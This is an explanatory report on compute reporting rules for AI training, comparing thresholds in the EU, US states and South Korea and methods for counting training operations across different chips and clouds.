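# Designing compute reporting rules that work across different chips, clouds and countries

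## What compute reporting rules are and which ones exist

Compute reporting rules are laws and regulations that require AI developers, cloud companies or chip owners to tell a public authority how much computing goes into building AI models, who does it and where. "Compute" means both this computing work and the machines that do it. Governments began writing such rules in 2023. Most of the rules attach duties to any model built with more than a set number of arithmetic steps.

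A compute reporting rule can require figures that every operator has, such as how many chips ran and for how many hours, or evidence that only chips with a particular built-in function can produce. This choice determines whether the rule still works when a developer moves to another make of chip, another cloud or another country.

### Training runs, chips and clouds

The models these rules address, such as those behind chatbots, are very large collections of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by passing data through the model, measuring the error in its output, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeating the process for weeks or months. A training run is one such job from start to finish. It usually begins with pre-training on a broad body of text, images or other data. Developers then train the model on narrower material (fine-tuning) and use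 reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Running the finished model to answer users, called inference, also uses compute. For a popular product, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. The rules below count training compute.

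Ordinary processors are too slow for this work, so developers use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google makes the TPU, Amazon the Trainium and Huawei the Ascend. Accelerators differ in speed, supported number formats and built-in security functions. A large run uses tens of thousands of connected accelerators. The developer may own them or rent them from a cloud company, which runs data centres and commonly charges by the chip-hour (one accelerator in use for one hour).

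Most of the laws measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part. Some texts say "integer or floating-point operations", which also covers chips that calculate in whole numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute used in a run to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two units are easy to confuse, and a legal text that confuses them regulates the wrong thing. A threshold in FLOP applies to a model however slowly its developer trained it. If the threshold is in FLOP/s, it covers any site with fast enough hardware, even if nobody trains a model there.

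The two quantities connect through a short formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds of running

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about what Nvidia's H100 reaches with 16-bit numbers), at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and less than a third of the threshold in California's law. If the run continued on the same machines for another 200 days, it would pass California's threshold as well.

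### Why regulators chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, if possible before those models existed. A model's capabilities can't be measured until it exists, and a developer can tune a model to a particular test. Training compute can be estimated in advance. Heim (2024) notes in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that developers can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, and that they have good reason to do so anyway because large training runs are expensive.

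The cost is the second attraction. Heim assumes a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, and calls it optimistic. At that price and the 40% utilisation assumed above, 10²⁵ operations cost about $12.5 million in chip time and 10²⁶ about $125 million. University departments and small start-ups do not spend that by accident, so a high threshold leaves them alone without any special exemption. (The exemption weakens as computing gets cheaper, which Heim concedes.)

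Training at this scale needs buildings full of scarce chips that draw a great deal of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives this as the reason compute is detectable in a way that data and algorithms are not. A government can also restrict who buys the chips. A cloud company can notice that a customer has used an enormous amount of computing without looking at the customer's model or data, both of which developers want to protect.

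Compute reporting rules are of little use unless training compute helps predict danger, and that link is less certain. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error rate falls as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which could barely add or multiply until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, where performance jumped. Models above a compute threshold are therefore more likely to have unexpected abilities, but the threshold can't be used to predict which ones will.

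Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. The same article cites estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace has held since October 2023, when the United States first wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ into an executive order, a developer could now get the same performance with about 5 × 10²⁴, half of the EU's much lower threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs also grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of the leading companies' ordinary products. Heim argues that a threshold should only trigger a closer look, not settle how the law treats a model. That is sensible, but the threshold would still need to be updated.

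### Developers, clouds and chips as reporters

The most direct route is to ask the developer. It knows the size of the model, the amount of data, the chips, the schedule and any work it split between its own data centres and rented ones. It can answer regardless of the make of chip it used. But the authority has to take the developer's word. Ansari compared the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom (where developers submit to testing voluntarily) and found that all three relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

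Cloud companies can report on their customers instead. For billing, they already record which accelerators a customer rented, how they were networked and how many chip-hours they ran. A rule can also require "know your customer" (KYC) checks, like those banks use, to establish who the customer is and who controls it. Ansari rates the use of billing records as deployable today. But each company's records cover only its own machines. They omit developers that own their data centres, and they understate the size of a run that a developer spreads over several clouds.

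The last route relies on the chip itself. Some accelerators can produce an attestation, a signed statement of their identity and sometimes of their software or state, which an outsider can verify. The signature depends on a root of trust, which consists of protected keys and start-up code inside the chip. In principle a chip could also sign a count of the operations it has performed, so that the authority would not have to trust the operator at all, but this does not exist in usable form. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but Ansari points out that they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, which makes them weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that proper on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper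 appeared in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

A hardware-feature rule depends on functions that some chips lack, and even an honest operator cannot comply without them. A minimal-quantity rule requires only figures that any operator can measure on any chip. Reports from developers and cloud providers can be based on such figures.

### The rules as of December 2026

Every general AI law in the table below puts its duties on the developer. Only American measures cover cloud providers and the owners of computing sites, and the government either withdrew those measures or never took them past the proposal stage. No rule in the table sets requirements for the chips themselves.

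| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Provider of the model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, sign of a general-purpose model | Provider of the model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Issued July 2025; indicative only |
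| California SB 53 | Developer, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer, with more duties for large ones | More than 10²⁶ operations | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI company | Cumulative training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure set by decree | In force since January 2026 |
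| US Executive Order 14110, models | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, sites | Owner of the computing cluster | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, with networking above 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department cloud rule | Cloud company, about foreign customers | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | Proposed January 2024 |
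| California SB 1047 | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |

The EU presumes that a model belongs in its stricter class once training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider must then notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, but can contest the classification by arguing from the model's capabilities. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the lower figure of 10²³ FLOP as an "indicative criterion" for whether something is a general-purpose model at all, which brings lighter duties. The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so training runs outside the EU count in full.

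The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mostly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software. The amending regulation does not amend any article between 50 and 56, so the presumption in Article 51 is unchanged. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

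The Commission may change the EU threshold, which it can do without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and national governments had urged it to do so, with tens of models about to reach the threshold. The Commission had not committed to a change. One group of researchers whom Ansari cites recommends 10²⁶, which would match the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea.

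California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, but it does not require them to report how many operations they used, on which chips or in which country. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The law also covers companies that have only begun a run of that size. The report they must publish with a new model lists the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and similar items, and the largest firms must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

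New York's original RAISE Act also used 10²⁶, and the amendments of March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two laws now match in many respects, with a few important differences. One difference that could matter for reporting is that New York gives its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that power as covering enforcement too. Under South Korea's Act, as under the American state laws, passing the compute threshold triggers safety duties.

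Of these rules, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to compute reporting in the strict sense. It required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also required owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report them, whatever they ran there. A cluster of that speed would contain 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

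No federal statute has replaced it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July and could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported a September Senate draft that would also override state laws and would let the federal government stop a model's release. If either of the drafts that override state laws passed, the California and New York laws in the table could lapse, so a company that builds its record-keeping around their exact wording is taking a risk.

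### One model under several rules

The rules in the table measure different things (total operations, operations per second, dollars) and require different parties to report. These differences are a nuisance when a model is trained in one building on one kind of chip, and a bigger problem for large developers, who often use several buildings or kinds of chip.

Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training with Trainium chips in an American cloud, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning with TPUs rented in Finland, and another 2 × 10²⁵ on Nvidia GPUs at its own site in South Korea. Each stage alone exceeds the EU's threshold, but only their sum, 1.1 × 10²⁶, exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶, and neither cloud provider handles more than 6 × 10²⁵. A threshold on site capacity might not cover any of the three sites if the company used smaller clusters for longer. Reports signed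 by the chips would work only if all three manufacturers offered the same function in a format that one authority could read. The company has all three figures and can add them up, provided that "one operation" means the same thing on a Trainium chip, a TPU and a GPU.

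## Choosing what the rule must find out and the least it needs to ask

The company that trained one model at three sites could report dozens of figures about the work, but most would be useless to any one authority. Which figures an authority should ask for depends on what it wants to know. Regulators and treaty negotiators have four main questions, and a figure that answers one often doesn't help answer the others.

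### Matching the question to the quantity

To decide which models need scrutiny, the authority needs the number of operations used to train each one. A site's computing speed doesn't show this, because its chips may spend the whole year answering chatbot users. The operator has to supply only the type and number of accelerators, how long they ran and at what utilisation, and anyone with these figures can repeat the calculation.

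In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Heim and three co-authors propose also asking for the model's basic dimensions, so that the authority can estimate the total in a second way. None of this requires chips with special functions, and the authority does not need serial numbers, customer names or data centre addresses.

If the rule must find out who could train such a model, there may be no operations to count because training may not have started. The authority needs to know the capacity of each large site, the speed of the network between its chips, and who controls the site. For a rented site, that includes the tenant, which is why cloud rules come with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The authority can also use capacity to work out the most computing a site could have done.

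To enforce its export restrictions on advanced accelerators, the United States needs to know the identity and location of individual chips. Owners can report an address for any make of chip, but a smuggler will report a false one. Inspectors can check serial numbers on site, or a chip can answer a coded challenge from a nearby server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in the answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

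Checking whether someone kept a promised limit is harder still. A state that promised to train nothing above 10²⁶ operations could truthfully report ten smaller runs and hide an eleventh that broke the limit. The other side therefore needs proof of what work was done on every chip that could have taken part in such a run, including chips said to be only serving users.

The general AI laws now in force deal with which models need scrutiny. The push for built-in chip functions comes largely from people worried about smuggled chips and broken promises. Much of the dispute between the two camps therefore arises because they want to know different things.

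### The case for proof from the chip

Advocates of hardware features start from the problem that rivals distrust each other. A company or state that suspects its rivals of ignoring a limit has a reason to ignore it too, and figures reported by those rivals will not remove the suspicion. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that rules on large-scale AI need claims that outsiders can verify, partly to stop this kind of race. Their report came out of a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

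Inspectors could verify such claims, but an inspector who sees enough to check a training run may also see how to copy it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe the ideal as a third party that looks at everything and reveals only whether each side complied. They doubt that the major powers would agree on any such body, so they propose building its role into the chip. A second processor, sealed in with the accelerator, would monitor the data and instructions going in and out and sign statements about them. Statements from many chips could be combined into a single claim, for example that a model used less than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Unlike any number of paper reports, the chips could also support the claim that nobody had ever trained a model above the limit on a given set of them.

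O'Gara and colleagues also make a commercial argument, that a government which knew what exported chips were doing might have less reason to block their sale. They concede that it would have to be extremely confident before it relaxed existing controls. They want research to begin early, because chips take years to design and nobody knows yet which rules governments will want, though some functions might need only a software update to existing chips.

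This argument works well for rival states but is much weaker for domestic regulation. A regulator can demand documents from a company, fine it for lying and protect employees who come forward, while one state has none of these powers over another. Tax authorities rely on self-reported figures under the same conditions as a domestic regulator, without a tamper-proof recording device in every office.

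### The case for plain figures

Much of the case for minimal-quantity rules comes from problems that the hardware researchers themselves acknowledge. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and networks among the open challenges, along with tampering and the privacy of chip owners. Ansari considers the protected environment on Nvidia's H100 the function most relevant to AI governance, because it sits on the accelerator itself. AMD's equivalent sits mainly on the ordinary processor next to the accelerator. A rule that required Nvidia's function would shut out an honest developer using TPUs or Ascend chips until Google or Huawei built something the authority accepted. It would also give Nvidia a legal advantage over its competitors.

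Such a rule would also become harder to use over time. If a cryptographic method fixed in the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip. Protected environments also have a poor security record. Ansari lists a series of attacks on SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors. A rule based on chip-hours needs only the peak speed of each new chip to stay usable.

Other governments' main objection is likely to be about control. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip could be required to install an update at set intervals, such as every three months, and would stop working without it. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down another country's data centres by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues recognise this problem. They want anyone to be able to audit the design, and they would allow the power to set the chip's rules to rest with anyone from its owner to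 a quorum of states. Ansari still expects many states to refuse remote disablement, and notes that nobody has worked out shared control in detail.

A chip that only signs reports is far less threatening than one that needs permission to run. But someone still has to vouch for the chip's keys, and that will usually be the manufacturer, which is subject to the laws of its home country.

Plain figures still have the weakness of any self-report: the rule by itself will not stop a company that is determined to lie.

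### Plain figures first, stronger proof where the stakes justify it

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Ansari proposes building oversight in layers. Domestic regulation comes first and uses existing cloud records, KYC checks and reporting duties. Countries could align these rules without a formal treaty, as they do with anti-money-laundering rules, by agreeing on common standards and reviewing each other's compliance. Agreements between two states would add export controls and chip tracking. A multilateral treaty would eventually add on-chip metering and proof of what a training run did, which are the least mature of these tools.

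Ansari also warns against passing laws that depend on technology nobody has built, since an unenforceable duty damages the regulator's credibility. Governments that want the technology should fund the research instead.

Physical inspection can also provide stronger proof without relying on the chip, and it needs no new technology. Ansari counts it among the core tools for verifying a treaty. Inspectors are expensive and can't watch continuously, but that may be acceptable for a handful of very large sites.

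With this approach, the later layers may never arrive. Governments can impose functions on new chips only while a few companies make all the advanced ones, and Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. A rule-writer can easily keep the option open by accepting a signed report from a chip as one way to prove a figure. Manufacturers would then have some reason to build chips that can sign reports, and developers without such chips could still comply.

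### Five tests for any reporting duty

The same five tests apply to training-run reports, cloud customer checks and on-chip attestation.

1. Can every vendor's product supply the information? An honest operator should be able to comply on any accelerator. Operation counts do well here. Even Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay hostile to current thresholds, grants that the number of operations in a training job doesn't depend on the hardware.
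2. Do operators already record it? The billing records of cloud companies pass this test, and so do their logs of power draw, which Ansari also lists. If nobody records a figure, every site needs new software to produce it, and the first years of reports will be full of mistakes.
3. Can an outsider check it? The authority needs a second route to the same number that doesn't run through the person who reported it. A cloud company's invoices can serve as a check on a developer's claim, for example.
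4. Does it expose secrets or give a foreign party control? Total chip-hours reveal little about how a model works. Its exact size and the amount of training data reveal more, and many developers keep them confidential. Control is a separate matter: a signed report could disclose almost nothing and still leave the operator dependent on a foreign company's keys.
5. What staff does the regulator need? Hooker points to a severe shortage of government staff with AI experience. One official with a spreadsheet can process a form with six numbers on it. Checking signatures from 100,000 chips of three makes takes specialists, or a contractor whom the authority has to trust.

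Some of these tests conflict. The more an outsider can check, the more the operator usually has to disclose, and a small office can't make much use of a very detailed report.

The list also favours plain figures over hardware features. A function that some vendors lack fails on availability by definition, and operators can't already be recording what their chips can't measure. Hardware features are most likely to do well on outside checks and secrecy. Between rival states, good results on those two might reasonably outweigh poor results on the rest.

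### Whether training compute is worth asking about

A figure can pass all five tests and still be the wrong thing to measure. Hooker argues that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds built on it are likely to fail. Part of the evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best daily entries with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

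That evidence is weaker than it looks. Hooker counts parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Aya 23 is also about two years newer than BLOOM, so the comparison mostly shows progress over time. At any given time, the largest training runs could still produce the most capable models.

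Hooker's other points are harder to answer. Techniques applied after the main training run, or while the model is in use, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one had safety training.

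The lower American threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, also had problems. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but, in Hooker's view, did not clearly pose more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a relative one. Authorities would rank each year's models on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for particular dangers, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. But authorities would need data on every model to rank them, so Hooker's proposal would require more reporting than the present thresholds do, and developers would still have to report training compute.

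Heim and Leonie Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, but defend it as a first filter because they argue that better measures come too late or cost too much. The JRC study considers a threshold in money instead, and finds no agreement on which costs to include. It puts the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million, little more than half the earlier figure based on Heim's price for an H100.

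The JRC paper also answers Hooker point by point. Hooker objects that small models can be dangerous, and the paper replies that the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. That is true, but the Commission first has to learn that the model exists, and a small model would not trigger a report based on compute. Hooker also objects that the numbers are arbitrary, and the paper replies that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that regulators should revise it as the field advances. This reply is stronger because it only requires compute to rank models in roughly the right order, and that order may not change much if every leading developer uses the same new techniques.

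Estimates of the compute used after pre-training have changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. By 2025 the JRC team was citing an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which they admit they would probably not have predicted a year earlier. They leave the compute used to run a finished model out of the threshold, on the ground that this happens downstream of the developer.

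Two papers from 2026 make that exclusion harder to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can fail, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have become relatively more important. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calls compute an increasingly limited proxy and recommends using capability tests alongside it, though it acknowledges that these are difficult to carry out.

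*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September sequel to the hardware survey, goes furthest, describing three ways in which capability now comes from outside the training run. A model can spend longer on a problem or try it many times, developers can connect it to tools and memory, and they can compress it until it runs on consumer hardware. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works on the problem for longer. If gaps that large were common, models that work for longer would fall below every threshold in force for systemic-risk or frontier models. None of the three regimes Ansari compares (EU, US and UK) attaches any duty to the computing used to run a model. Even so, Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen.

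According to *The Closing Window* (2026), that screen works only if training an advanced model requires a large cluster that somebody monitors and models below the threshold stay harmless. A count of operations per model can't confirm either condition. Only tests on actual models can establish that those below the threshold are harmless. Checking the first condition requires knowing who owns the large sites, which is a reason to ask for site capacity as well. Reports of capacity from site owners would also reflect growth in both training and running models, because capacity is the same for either use, although the reports would not separate the two.

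An authority could also ask how many chip-hours went into running each large model, which the model's host should be able to report for any hardware. This figure would be a rough substitute for the number of users, which Heim and Koessler suggest combining with training compute to catch the most widely used models. It would be a poor guide to ability, though, because a mediocre chatbot with a billion users would use far more chip-hours than a much more capable model that spent a month on one hard problem.

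## Counting operations the same way on different chips

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations treats developers equally only if they all count operations the same way. Heim noted in the paper on compute thresholds that there was no standard method in 2024. Heim was not very worried about precision, because each new generation of models used about ten times as much compute as the last. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but it doesn't help with one close to it.

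The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is now the closest thing to a standard. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers. The annex gives two formulas, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model.

### Starting from the chips

The annex calls this the hardware-based approach. It is the formula for training compute given earlier, written in symbols:

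C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s and U their average utilisation.

A hypothetical developer trains a model for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds, on 3,000 GPUs rented from a cloud company and 2,000 accelerators from another vendor, all working with 16-bit numbers.

| | Rented GPUs | Other vendor's chips |
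|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (N) | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Time (L) | 5.184 million seconds | 5.184 million seconds |
| Peak speed of each chip (H) | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Utilisation (U) | 40% | 35% |
| Training compute (C) | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The whole run uses about 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

For runs on mixed hardware like this one, the European Commission suggests using the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Here that average is 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the developer averages utilisation the same way, the result is 38%, and the formula gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about 2% too low, because the faster chips also had higher utilisation, which should have counted for more in the average. The error would be larger if the chips differed more. The developer can avoid it by calculating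 the operations for each type of chip separately and adding the results.

Utilisation is the input most likely to be wrong. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. The JRC study by Heim and co-authors gives 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. But the annex does not define utilisation, and common monitoring software uses the same word for the share of time in which a chip was doing anything. That figure can be close to 100% on a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed. If the hypothetical developer put 100% into the formula, it would report 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than two and a half times the true number.

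### Starting from the model

The architecture-based approach needs no information about the hardware. Each training step consists of a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The developer multiplies the number of steps by the operations in each. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in every step, the annex gives a shortcut:

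C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so it adds about four.

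In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations. The hypothetical run would use enough operations to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on about 13.4 trillion tokens. Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so another model in the annex, which went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a token count (D) of about 10 trillion.

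Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, Heim and co-authors include only the active parameters in the parameter count, P. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer that used the full parameter count would report 1.2 × 10²⁶, above even California's threshold. Parameters that the developer keeps fixed during a stage of training also require fewer operations, about four per token instead of six.

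The shortcut leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the JRC study gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations using the shortcut and 4.06 × 10²⁵ using a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. But very long texts made up only about 5% of that model's training, and a developer that trained mainly on them would need the detailed calculation.

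The JRC study is less convincing on models that use only about one bit per parameter. It suggests that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. But it gets that number by dividing 6 by an estimated energy saving, and a chip can use less energy without performing fewer operations. If the chip replaces a multiplication and an addition with a single addition, the count should fall by about half.

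### How accurate an estimate has to be

The JRC study compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and found that their results typically differed by a factor of 1.4. Earlier work cited in the study found that the results usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs.

A developer knows its own inputs, so its compute estimate should be more accurate than an outsider's. The European Commission allows any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

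If the hypothetical run is reported as 8.0 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The true figure could also be above the threshold for any other estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Conversely, a developer could report as much as 1.43 × 10²⁵ for a model that was really below the threshold.

The annex does not explain how to treat a model in this range. The simplest approach is to use the best estimate, but then a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose whichever assumptions give the lowest number. An authority could reduce that incentive by asking for a short report from 7.7 × 10²⁴ upwards and keeping the threshold for heavier duties at 10²⁵.

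Heim and co-authors recommend calculating both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower number. This seems an odd choice for a rule with a threshold. If the two estimates were 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the model would fall below a 10²⁵ threshold, while the ordinary average would put it exactly at the threshold.

The two methods are also not always independent. Many developers calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six operations for each parameter, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. If they put that utilisation into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is 6 × P × D again. Comparing the two totals can then reveal an arithmetic error, but not a wrong parameter count, because that would affect both.

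In 2024, Heim advised calculating operations from the model's design. The JRC study prefers the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. This choice makes sense for a rule that has to cover many kinds of model, but it makes the details of chip speed matter more.

### What the number format changes

A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If the GPUs in the hypothetical run used 8-bit numbers at twice the peak speed and the same utilisation, their share would rise from 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.24 × 10²⁵ operations. That alone exceeds the EU threshold, and the other vendor's chips would bring the total to 1.43 × 10²⁵. The cloud company's invoice would still list 4.32 million chip-hours.

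This increase is real work, because with twice as many operations the GPUs could process about twice as much data for the same model. If the developer instead trained the original model on the original data, the GPUs would finish their share in half the time using 8-bit numbers, and the operation count would not change.

The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the number format. This suits a threshold meant to track what a model can do because, according to the JRC study, models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in ability whether the chips used 32, 16 or 8 bits. If training with even shorter formats needed more operations for the same result, equal counting would somewhat overstate the abilities of those models.

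The developer therefore has to record which format it used at each stage. Many jobs mix formats, but multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers) accounts for nearly all the work, so only the format used for those multiplications matters. If jobs in different formats share a chip and the logs can't separate them, Heim and co-authors suggest assuming the shortest format. This can overstate the total, which gives the developer a reason to keep better logs.

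The AI Act also refers only to floating-point operations. Heim recommended the broader word "operations" so that training with whole numbers would count too, as it does under California's law. The difference has had little practical effect because most training uses floating-point numbers, but a new rule can avoid the gap by using "operations".

### Units that measure chips

American export controls use a unit that stays the same when a chip changes format. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) calls it "total processing performance", or TPP:

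TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula has a factor of 2 because chip makers conventionally count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

Each GPU in the hypothetical run performs 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, which gives 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 again. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest score counts, so a manufacturer can't get a chip under the limit by advertising only its lowest-scoring format.

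TPP works well for deciding which chips a country may export, but it would be a poor basis for a training threshold because it weights each operation by its bit length. An 8-bit training run would count half as much as a 16-bit run with the same number of operations, even though the two models would be about equally capable.

The United States still uses TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of certain exports to China if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit is a sign that peak speed does not fully describe what a chip can do.

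Researchers often use a third unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

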